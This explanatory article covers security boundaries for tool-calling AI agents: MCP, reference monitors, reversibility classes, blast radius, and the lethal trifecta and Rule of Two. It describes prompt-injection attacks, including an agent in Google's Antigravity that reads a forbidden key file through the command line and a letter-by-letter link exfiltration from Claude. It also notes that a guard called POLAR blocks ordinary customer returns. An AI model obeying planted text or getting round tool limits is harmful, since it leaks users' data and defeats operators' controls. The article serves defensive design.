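# Security boundaries for language models that call tools

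## How a model calls a function, and what a security boundary is

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can draft an email but cannot send one. Developers connect the model to other software through tool calls, also known as function calls. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a function and its arguments. A separate program may then execute the request. With the right tools, the combined system can search a company's files, change a customer's record or pay an invoice. Developers usually call such a system an agent, or an assistant when it works for one person.

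A wrong answer in a chat window does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it, but a wrong tool call takes effect as soon as a program executes it. Much of the debate is about whether to put the check that stops a bad call in the text the model reads or in the software that carries out its requests. Knowing exactly which part of the system does what helps in judging between the two.

### One request, three calls

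Suppose a user asks an office assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The assistant has three tools, which search files, read a file, and send email from the user's account. A host program, ordinary software from the assistant's developer, runs the conversation.

The host first sends the model the user's request and a definition of each tool. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a definition contains a name, a description of when and how to use the function, and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The email tool's schema might list a recipient, a subject, a body and an attachment. The tool's code stays with the developer. The model receives only the schema and, later, the results, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

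The model first responds with a search request instead of an answer for the user. The request contains the search tool's name, the search words, and an identifier that the host uses to match the result to the request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes this format. The host runs the search, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model responds without another request.

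| Request from the model | What the other software does | What enters the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Search the files for the quarterly report | Runs the search with the user's file permissions | A list of file names |
| Read one of those files | Opens the file | The full text of the report |
| Email the report to Alice's address | Hands the message to the mail server under the user's account | A confirmation |

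Everything in the middle column happens outside the model, in the tool layer, which includes all the software between a request and its effect. It consists of the host program, any gateway or tool server behind it, the credentials, and the sandbox, or closed-off environment, in which a tool may run. Anthropic tells developers that "the model never runs anything on its own." *Function calling using LLMs* (Prakash, 2025) describes the model's output as a data structure that another program receives and executes. If the host discarded the third request, no email would be sent, whatever the model told the user. The model also has no mailbox or password, so it can send email only through credentials that the tool layer holds.

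A model can request several calls in one response, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. Some tools also run outside the developer's control. Anthropic runs the loop for web search and code execution on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives those calls only after they have finished.

*Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, an Aalto University course page, calls the gap between request and execution the "execution boundary". There, the application parses the arguments, validates them and decides whether the call should run. The boundary gives no protection if the host executes every well-formed request. Developers can easily skip these checks. Prakash's article, for example, warns about the security risks of eval, a Python function that runs text as code, but its own sample code passes the model's argument string straight to eval.

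### One sequence of tokens

A model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The host may store instructions, documents and tool results separately, but they all end up in that sequence, as do the tool definitions. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions, and bills for them as input tokens. By the time the assistant is ready to write to Alice, the sequence holds the developer's instructions, three tool definitions, the user's request, a list of file names and the whole text of the report. Labels mark where each part begins, but they are tokens too. Training teaches models to give the parts different weight, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

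Current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. A sentence in the quarterly report that reads like an instruction can therefore influence the model's next call, much as the user's own request does. Text that does this and makes the model act against the intent of its user or operator is called prompt injection.

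### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

In the simplest systems, the developer writes the list of tools into the host. Prakash gives the example of a shopping assistant with three functions fixed in its code, and observes that the fixed list limits the assistant but makes it easier to secure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a host fetch the list while it is running. Anthropic popularised the protocol from November 2024, and by May 2026 the US National Security Agency considered it the de facto standard for communication among AI services (*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2026).

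MCP standardises the roles of programs and the messages they exchange. Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier version of the specification, defines a host as the AI application, a client as a connector inside it, and a server as a program that offers tools or data. MCP was partly inspired by the Language Server Protocol, which gave programming tools one common way to support many programming languages. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client sends a server a "tools/list" request and receives the tools' names, descriptions and argument schemas. To use a tool, the client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments. The office assistant could use one company's server for file search and another's for email, without the developer having to write a separate connection for each. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays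 with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs.

The July 2026 version also removed sessions, so every request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The specification warns that the identifier is only a name, so a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it.

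MCP leaves most permission decisions to the developers who build on it. The specification makes the host responsible for security policy and consent. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny calls. It does require clients to treat a server's annotations about its tools' behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server. The NSA quotes the MCP documentation's statement that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." For example, if the host passes on a request to email a stranger, the message format will not block it. The NSA adds that many implementations omit authentication entirely.

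### What makes a check a boundary

A security boundary is a mechanism that allows or refuses every request and that the requester cannot alter, persuade or bypass. Suppose the developer wants the office assistant to email colleagues only. The developer could write that rule into the model's instructions, and the model might follow it nearly every time. But the model would then be checking its own requests, and whether it followed the rule would depend on what else was in its input. Alternatively, a few lines of code in the host could compare the recipient with the company directory and discard the request if there is no match. That code is a boundary, provided the model has no other route to the mail server, such as a tool that runs arbitrary commands.

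The idea comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on machines whose users held different security clearances and could all write programs. Any of those users might be hostile, so the expert panel behind the study wanted the machine to limit each program to the data that its user had permission to reach. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a table of permitted uses. Anderson set three requirements:

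- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Commercial systems of the time did not meet this standard. On one machine running the GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check during most of the operating system's work on the program's behalf. That broke the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor broke the third, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse fully. Trial attacks could not replace that analysis because, as Anderson argued, a system's security is still unknown after testers fail to break in.

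A language model makes a poor reference monitor for its own requests because people can persuade it to make exceptions, and its range of possible inputs is far too large to test completely. Anderson's requirements don't mention persuasion, since a memory check can't be persuaded.

Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The paper also listed eight design principles, including complete mediation, which it called the primary underpinning of protection. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, so the assistant's tenth email of the day gets the same check as its first. The paper noted that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and tool calls make that requirement hard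 to meet. A mail server can verify that a request came from the user's assistant, but it cannot determine whether the user's words or a sentence in some file led the model to make it. Anderson's reference monitor has the same problem, because it assumes that all users are positively identified at all times.

Another of the eight, least privilege, gives every program and user only the access that the job requires. Sending Alice the report requires read access to one folder and the ability to send one message, which is much less than a full login to the user's mailbox. The principle of fail-safe defaults refuses any access that hasn't been explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder justified this by arguing that a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse too much, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty rule for forbidding access tends to let something through, possibly for a long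 time. An email tool follows this principle if it sends only to a list of permitted recipients, rather than to anyone who isn't on a list of banned ones.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered all this as warnings rather than absolute rules, and with assistants some compromise is unavoidable. In *GoEx*, a design for software that executes models' actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that developers can easily make a model safe by giving it no credentials, but the model then loses its usefulness.

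### Authority and authorisation

The assistant can email anyone, but the user asked it to email Alice. Its authority is what it can technically do with its tools and credentials. Authorisation is permission for a particular action, which comes from the user's request and the operator's rules. An email to a stranger is within the assistant's authority but outside its authorisation, and the mail server still delivers it because the login is valid.

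Older systems could often treat access and authorisation as the same thing. Saltzer and Schroeder use "authorise" to mean "grant access". In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print the passenger list, so that the right level of management reviews any request for the list from a law enforcement agency. The airline grants the access the job requires and relies on the reservation agent's judgement in using it. An AI assistant's job changes with every message. The assistant has the same mailbox login in the morning, when the user wants a report sent to Alice, and in the afternoon, when the user wants a document summarised and has authorised no email.

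The NSA describes a case in which users of the MCP server for GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf. Malicious or compromised tools could then read a user's private projects and publish the contents in public ones without the user's knowledge. The tools didn't need a stolen password because the user had already granted them access.

Developers can narrow the gap when they design a tool. The Aalto course tells them to ask whether the tool exposes only the authority they want to grant. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the order number is known from an earlier step, the refund function should not have a parameter for it, and the code should supply it. OpenAI gives this as general advice on writing functions, but following it also removes a value that a misled model could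 get wrong. Alice's address is harder to handle this way because it depends on what the user asks for that day, so the developer cannot know it in advance.

### How a call differs from text

A user can throw away an email that the assistant has only drafted, but once the mail server has sent it, nobody can reliably get it back. Drafts and calls therefore differ in reversibility, which means how far somebody can restore the state before an action, and who is able to do it. Calls also have a larger blast radius, which means everything that a wrong or hijacked call, or a series of them, could affect. This can include every file and contact that the credentials open, whereas a bad draft reaches one reader. A third difference involves the trigger source, which is the person, text, event or program whose influence led to the call. A draft has no effect until a person acts on it, but a call can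 follow from a sentence in a file that no person has read. Patil and colleagues built GoEx to undo actions and limit damage. The software reverses an unwanted action where the tool allows it. For actions that nobody can undo after a while, such as sending email, it falls back on restricting permissions, for instance by letting the model read messages but not send them.

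## Reversibility: what can be undone after a call

After the office assistant emails the quarterly report to Alice, the host's copy of the conversation contains the model's request and the mail server's confirmation, and Alice's mailbox contains the message. The host can delete those entries from the conversation, and the model will then continue as if it had never asked to send anything, but Alice will still have the report.

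*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is what has accumulated in the model's context, and the host can always roll it back by cutting the context short. The world state is the set of changes the agent has made outside the context, and how far these can be rolled back depends on the action. Improving the model doesn't make an action easier to undo: "A better planner cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered."

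Rolling back an agent's own record without undoing its outside actions can lead the agent to repeat them. Developers save checkpoints of long-running agents so that they can restore an earlier state after a fault. Suppose an agent pays an invoice after its last checkpoint and the developer then restores that checkpoint. The payment stands, but the agent no longer has a record of it or the identifier needed to confirm or cancel it, and may well pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls this an unrecorded external effect and reports no general mechanism for tying arbitrary outside effects to an agent's checkpoints.

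*ACRFence* (2026) points out that research on fault-tolerant computers has long dealt with the same difficulty, known there as the output commit problem. Language models make it harder. In the paper's experiments, agents produced different tool calls after a restore, and checks for duplicates missed them. ACRFence's remedy is to have a second, smaller model compare the meaning of each new irreversible call with that of earlier ones. This may catch many repeats, but it again relies on a model's judgement, which has the weakness that Anderson's reference monitor was meant to avoid. Few systems offer any recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep state between sessions and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

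### Restoring and compensating

Exact restoration puts the world back as it was. If an agent creates a file and nobody has opened it, deleting the file restores the earlier state. Compensation is a further action that leaves things in a state people will accept. A shop can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer has been without the money for some days, and both transactions stay on the bank statement.

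Planning compensation in advance comes from databases. Under the saga pattern, a designer splits a long job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating step that makes up for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the pattern to agents and proposes that a rule permitting an action should also permit its compensation. The paper warns that some effects have no compensation, and that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

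Zhai and his co-authors sort actions into four groups: those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that somebody can compensate for, and irreversible ones. Doing an action and then its exact inverse has the same effect as doing nothing. Suppose a user changes a request halfway through a task, and an earlier action now conflicts with it. If that action was compensable, somebody has to bear the burden of compensating for it, whatever algorithm the agent uses. If it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully meet the new request. This result follows almost directly from the definitions. Developers who want agents to handle changed requests better therefore have to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end.

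Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. The office assistant scores two thirds because searching and reading change nothing, but sending an email has no exact inverse. The ratio counts tools rather than calls, so an assistant that sends one email a month gets the same score as one that sends hundreds.

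### Three conditions and five classes

A stricter account of restoration comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from November 2026. They set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

- Somebody has recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The person or program on whose authority the agent acts can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
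- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log may record every detail of a change without letting anyone reverse it. These conditions yield five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
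| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an accepted equivalent | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask for each action |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or compensate for the effect, as with disclosure | Never act alone |

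Searching the user's files for the quarterly report and reading it are both R0, as long as neither tool has side effects. Emailing it to Alice is R4. Saving the email as a draft would be R1, because the user could delete the draft before anyone else saw it.

Zhai and his co-authors give the sent email as an example of a compensable action, with a correction as the compensation. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Each classification suits different mistakes. If the email gave the wrong date for a meeting, a second email repairs most of the damage, but if it had the company's salary list attached, a correction can't undo the disclosure. For an assistant with access to private files, R4 seems the safer rule, though it treats a harmless thank-you note like a leak. Under Waghmare and Sufi's convention,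 a change that only incidentally notifies somebody keeps the class of the change itself, but they acknowledge that the distinction between intended delivery and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

Their software assigns the classes with fixed rules and no language model. Each tool has a record giving the class of its broadest effect, and further rules can lower the class for particular arguments. These rules have to be narrow, because a database query that begins with SELECT looks like a read but can call functions that change data. A tool without a record counts as R4, unless trusted hints from its server support a lower class. An operator can also claim R1 for edits to a private file by having the file copied before each edit. If the software gets no confirmation that the copy exists, the edit goes back to its original class. No such arrangement can lower the class of a disclosure.

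### What MCP's own hints leave out

Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool, which give some indication of whether a call can be undone. They cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat the same call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. The cautious defaults treat a tool with no hints as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside parties. Many servers leave the hints out, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

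Hints can help a program decide when to show a confirmation dialog, but they don't enforce anything. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original review, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust.

Even hints written in good faith leave out much of what matters for recovery. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and assigned each tool to one of five classes. For the 481 tools with comparable hints, they took the hints at face value and translated them into the same classes. The hints and the registry gave the same class for 363 tools, while the hints gave a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. No combination of hints can express R2, because the protocol has no hint for compensation. If a client required approval from R2 upwards and relied on the hints, it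 would let through 20 tools that it would stop under the registry, and stop 41 that it would let through. Ten of the tools that the registry labels irreversible had read-only hints.

None of this shows which side is right, because the registry's labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. Agreement was good at both ends of the scale, where 28 of 34 tools labelled R0 and 30 of 34 labelled R4 kept their labels, but only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 did. R1 is the class that would let an agent change something without asking first, so an operator would rely most on the labels with the least agreement. One co-author's AI-assisted review isn't enough to establish how many labels are wrong, but it suggests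 that even people who work with the definitions every day find it hard to say when a change is restorable.

By the registry's own count, 333 tools change nothing, and 115 of the remaining 203 are R4. If those proportions are roughly right, undo can cover fewer than half of the tools that change something.

### Testing a guard on old attacks

Classifying each call separately misses danger that builds up over several calls. Reading the quarterly report and sending an email are each harmless, but an assistant that has read private files can email their contents to someone outside. Waghmare and Sufi therefore added a session guard. Once the assistant has read any data in a session, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all the destinations are on an approved list.

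The researchers tested the session guard on records of 2,158 earlier runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Of the 949 runs that contained an injection, the attacker succeeded in 47, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular call. The session guard would have paused all 29 calls for approval. A simpler rule that requires approval for any write would have paused 18, and one that requires it only for high-severity actions would have paused 9.

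All 11 extra cases came from the suite's simulated Slack workspace, and all depend on how the guard classifies web fetches. Fetching a page sends a request to somebody else's server, and the address can contain private text, so the session guard treats a fetch as a possible leak. When the researchers counted web fetches as ordinary reads instead, the guard caught 18 of 29 cases, the same number as the simpler rule. The advantage therefore comes from recognizing that a web fetch can leak data, rather than from the five classes as a whole.

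Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, only slightly more than the 1,895 times under the read/write rule. Both figures are high, at about three requests for every two runs. Because this was a replay, it could not show how users would have answered or what the agent would have done after a refusal. The researchers also did not test whether an attacker could tamper with the guard.

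### Three ways to provide an undo

In 2024, Patil and colleagues introduced GoEx, a different way of supervising agents that relies on undo. They argue that people find it hard to check code or a proposed action in advance, but much easier to judge the outcome. In what they call post-facto validation, the agent acts first, then the user reviews the result and keeps or reverses it. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concede that for an audit report one might prefer to check the process.

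One of the two ways GoEx can reverse an action is to make an inverse call, which it takes from a table or requests from the model. The GoEx paper says that a model-written inverse "gives no guarantees". The system records whether each inverse worked, which is meant to keep the model from getting the same kind of call wrong twice, and developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves. For databases and files, GoEx can also test the action and its inverse in an isolated container first. But the model writes that test too, so if it misunderstands the action, the test could contain the same mistake.

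The other way is versioning. GoEx can hold a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, or keep earlier versions of files in Git, which programmers use to track changes. Versioning doesn't depend on the model producing a correct inverse, and for databases it guarantees that the change can be undone before the user accepts it. It takes more time and storage, and other users of a database may have to wait while the transaction stays open.

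Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, do the essential work before the action. They wanted several agents to work on the same system at once, which sometimes requires undoing changes that arrived in the wrong order. Deletions often destroy the very information that an undo needs, so every CoAgent tool that writes has three parts:

1. The prepare step saves whatever the inverse will need.
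2. The exec step carries out the action.
3. The reverse step restores the earlier state, using the saved material.

When a tool deletes a database, the prepare step first saves the database's structure and all its rows. In a test with 71 maintenance tasks on a small computer cluster, a separate tool-building model produced 12 tools that write, and all 12 had an executable reverse. This is encouraging for administrative work on systems the operator controls. But CoAgent deletes the saved material when the session commits its changes, so someone who notices a mistake after the commit can't use it to undo the change.

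POLAR checks for a way back before it lets an agent act. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, start from a hand-written list of which tools can reverse which others. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches the list for a sequence of inverse actions and compares it with the current data. Each inverse step receives a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse gets the list author's confidence in it, and a compensation gets that confidence reduced by the expected loss:

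score of a compensating step = confidence × (1 − loss)

A step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05 scores 0.855, and an irreversible step scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

On τ²-bench, POLAR improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. With airline bookings, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points and lowered those of the two stronger ones. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to those, it refused nearly every change. The model they tested still gained 0.087 points over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. At least for weak models, much of the benefit may therefore come from making fewer changes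 rather than from the search for inverses. POLAR also never carries out the inverse it finds, and the researchers say that finding one doesn't prove that recovery would work.

### An email, a table and a shared file

None of the three systems can undo sending an email. GoEx can undo deleting one, because it keeps a local copy first. CoAgent marks external mail and payments as unrecoverable and holds them until every agent earlier in the order has committed. That avoids sending an email based on another agent's unfinished work, but it won't stop one that was wrong from the start. POLAR's scale gives external side effects a score of 0, so it would block any email, even the one to Alice that the user asked for.

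Whether a deleted table can be restored depends on what happened before the deletion. CoAgent can rebuild it from the copy made in the prepare step. GoEx can cancel the deletion while the transaction is still open. If GoEx relies on a model-written inverse instead, the model has the deletion command and the table's structure, so it can recreate the table but not its rows. The chance to cancel can be gone by the time a call returns. In Waghmare and Sufi's test of a tool for SQLite, a small database system, the tool had committed each update by the time it returned a result, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. POLAR makes no backup of its own, and its verdict is only as accurate as the list's entry for that deletion.

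Restoring a shared file can destroy work. Suppose the assistant edits a document, a colleague then corrects another paragraph, and the user restores the version from before the assistant's edit. This removes the colleague's correction along with the assistant's mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A more careful procedure compared the original text, the assistant's version and the current one. When the edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the assistant's change and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

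They found similar problems with databases and Git. Dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a test that only checks whether the original state has returned would pass despite the lost row. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

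CoAgent handles later changes better than a plain restore does, because it reverses and reapplies writes in order. But this works only for changes made through its own tools, so if a colleague edits the document in an ordinary editor, CoAgent has no record of the edit. GoEx's file versions can bring back the old text, but somebody still has to decide what to do with everything written since.

### Text can be irreversible too

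Text isn't always reversible either. A reader may act on a wrong answer within seconds, by taking the wrong dose of a medicine or sending money to the wrong account, and deleting the answer afterwards doesn't undo the harm. An answer can also leak data while the user simply has the chat open. If the chat program automatically loads images or link previews, it sends a request to whatever address the model has written, and that address can contain private information from the conversation.

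Both cases weaken the contrast between drafts and calls. The leaking link is a tool call that nobody labelled as one, because a program takes the model's output and sends a request to an outside server. Developers should treat it as a tool call, and the host can block requests to unknown addresses just as it can block an email. The wrong dose does harm only if a person acts on it. That person can doubt the answer or look it up first, which may prevent the harm but can't undo it. Recovery depends on whether something has left the operator's control. A sentence on a screen has left it as soon as somebody reads it, and a tool call can send something beyond the operator's control without anyone reading anything.

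### Why reversibility measures neither severity nor permission

An agent that switches off a hospital's booking system for an hour can switch it back on, but patients will have missed appointments in the meantime. Sending the thank-you note is irreversible but harms nobody. Waghmare and Sufi also note that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and they don't offer their classes as a replacement for judging how bad an outcome would be.

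The class of a call also doesn't show whether anybody permitted it. Opening the salary folder when the user asked only for the quarterly report is R0 and unauthorised, while the email to Alice is R4 and exactly what the user wanted. POLAR treats the two questions as one. In its retail tests, the calls it blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers ask for every day. With one model, it blocked 150 attempts to process a return. The researchers suggest that refusing such requests may explain the lower scores in retail, but their logs don't record which of the calls a customer had asked for.

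## Blast radius: how far one bad call can reach

Even when nobody can undo a call, the operator can limit its blast radius, which is how far the damage could spread. The blast radius depends on the agent's authority, whatever the model's goal. If the office assistant's login opens every folder in the company, all of those folders are within the blast radius, even if the assistant has only opened the one with the quarterly report.

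OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how far a bad call can reach using three measures. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with all security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent can't send one alone, but it has already read the sensitive records, which could still leak through another permitted route.

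A wide blast radius doesn't make an accident likely, or permanent. All eight combinations are possible:

| Reach and likelihood | Somebody can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, likely | An agent with vague instructions tidies a shared drive and misplaces thousands of files, but the drive has a log of every move | An assistant that reads strangers' emails all day can forward any message in the mailbox |
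| Wide, unlikely | An agent that reads only its developers' notes can change a display setting for every user | An agent that reads only its developers' notes holds a key that can delete the live database and every backup |
| Narrow, likely | An assistant often saves a draft in the wrong one of two folders | An assistant that often misspells names sends one user's thank-you notes |
| Narrow, unlikely | A well-tested assistant puts a meeting on the wrong day of a private calendar | A well-tested assistant emails one colleague the wrong time for lunch |

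A better model can make a bad call less likely, but reducing how far a bad call can reach requires changing the agent's tools, its credentials or the limits on their use.

### What determines the reach

The more general a tool is, the harder it is to list its effects in advance. An order-lookup function does one thing, while a tool that runs arbitrary commands can do whatever its login allows, including things that a narrower tool blocks. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of Simon Willison's notes, describes an example from November 2025. The security firm PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's programming tool, whose file-reading functions would not open a file of access keys. The agent then read the file through the command line.

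How far a bad call can reach also depends on whose credentials the tool uses. These can belong to an administrator, to a service account that the whole application shares, or to the person in the conversation. GoEx tries to release as few credentials as possible for each task. For actions that can't be undone, it falls back on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, which limits the worst case to what the user is willing to risk. A user might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but want the agent kept away from their bank. GoEx stores the user's keys on the user's device, looks for the name of a service in the user's request, and releases only the matching key. A request to send a message on Slack, for example, releases only the Slack key. The model's code then runs in an isolated container with that key.

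This matching is crude. A request to summarise an email from the bank could also release the bank's key, because it contains the word "bank". The Slack key gives access to everything the user can access in Slack, not just one channel. But GoEx searches only the user's own request, so a sentence planted in a file can't release the key to a second service.

An agent's total exposure is the number of records per call times the number of calls, so a search that returns 100 orders at a time exposes 5,000 in 50 calls, even if each call looks modest. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) reports tests on six agents that answer questions from databases, two of them commercial services. None blocked the full range of attacks, and replacing the underlying model shifted the weaknesses without removing them. The paper recommends limiting how much an agent discloses over a whole session, as well as in each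 answer. It also treats resource drain as a primary security risk. An agent stuck running expensive queries can cost its operator money without leaking or changing any records.

Restrictions on where data can go are hard to get right. Anthropic had designed the web-fetching tool in its Claude chat service to open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul described using this to extract a user's name, home city and employer, by leading Claude through a series of links that each revealed one letter. The tool permitted every address in the series. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

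When an agent has memory, one bad call can affect later sessions. OpenAI warns that harmful text in an agent's stored context can influence later tasks and even other users. A limit of 50 calls per session therefore protects much less than it seems to, because one planted note could misdirect calls in every later session.

### An example with 200,000 customers

Suppose an online shop has records of 200,000 customers, each with at least one order, and an attacker hijacks the support agent that answers questions about late parcels. How much the attacker can get depends on which of three designs the shop chose.

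In the first design, the agent has a tool that runs any SQL command with administrator rights. The attacker can read all 200,000 records, though this may take many queries because the results have to fit into the model's input. The attacker can also change or delete them all with a single command. The same login gives access to the rest of the database, including prices and staff accounts.

In the second design, the agent can only look up one order at a time by its number, and the host stops it after 50 calls in a session. The attacker can read 50 orders, which belong to at most 50 customers, or one in 4,000. The tool can't change anything, but it still uses the shop's own login, so any customer's order could be among the 50, particularly if order numbers are sequential and easy to guess. An attacker who can start 4,000 sessions could reach every customer, so the shop needs a limit across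 sessions as well.

The third design uses the same lookup tool with the signed-in customer's permissions. The host supplies the customer's identity, so the model can't alter it, and the database refuses requests for anyone else's orders. This customer has placed three orders, so the agent can read only those three.

| | SQL with administrator rights | Lookup with the shop's login | Lookup with the customer's rights |
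|---|---|---|---|
| Readable in one session | All 200,000 customers' records and the rest of the database | 50 orders from at most 50 customers | 3 orders from 1 customer |
| Changeable in one session | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Readable in 4,000 sessions under one customer's login | No more than before | Orders from up to 200,000 customers | The same 3 orders |

All three agents could run on the same model and be equally easy to hijack. In the third design, a customer who hijacks the agent can learn only what the shop's order page would show them. The remaining danger comes from third parties, such as a seller who plants text in a delivery note that the agent reads. The seller might then obtain that customer's three orders, but only if the agent can send them out.

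### Judging permissions in combination

Waghmare and Sufi's session guard checks for dangerous combinations of calls while an agent is running. Companies can also check for these combinations when deciding which tools to grant, and OpenAI advises them to review each capability both alone and in combination with others.

The best-known rule about combinations, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), warns against giving an agent three things together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the private data sent out. A single tool can supply all three. For example, GitHub's MCP server could open private projects, read public issues that anyone can write, and publish in public projects. Willison adds that MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident,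 because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor can check every mixture.

Willison concludes that the reliable protection is to remove one of the three, usually the outgoing connection. Vendors have done this repeatedly after researchers demonstrated attacks on their products. Andrew Bullen of the payments company Stripe reached a similar conclusion in a talk in March 2026, according to the notes in *Lethal Trifecta*. He argued that most of a company's agents need private data and that filtering out untrusted content makes them much less useful, so the outgoing connection is the one to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests, but a planted instruction can still distort the answer the user receives.

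The trifecta covers only data theft. Blue41, a security company, argues that this focus suited earlier agents, which mostly retrieved information, but leaves out the harm agents can do by acting. A hijacked support agent with a refund tool could empty the shop's account without revealing any customer data. In a talk, Bullen proposed a "lethal bifecta" to cover such harmful changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes in actions as well. It lists three properties:

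- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of three things within a session. These are processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta gives the example of a spam message that tries to turn an email assistant against its user. The developer can remove the first capability by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or the second by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict the third, the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have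 a person approve each draft. An agent can also change which two capabilities it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

Willison objected two days later, in *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent with no private data can still do damage if hostile text controls its actions. Meta's example of this combination is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites. A malicious page might get this assistant to book every free appointment at a clinic. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim it prevents every harm, but the objection applies to anyone who uses the rule as a complete test.

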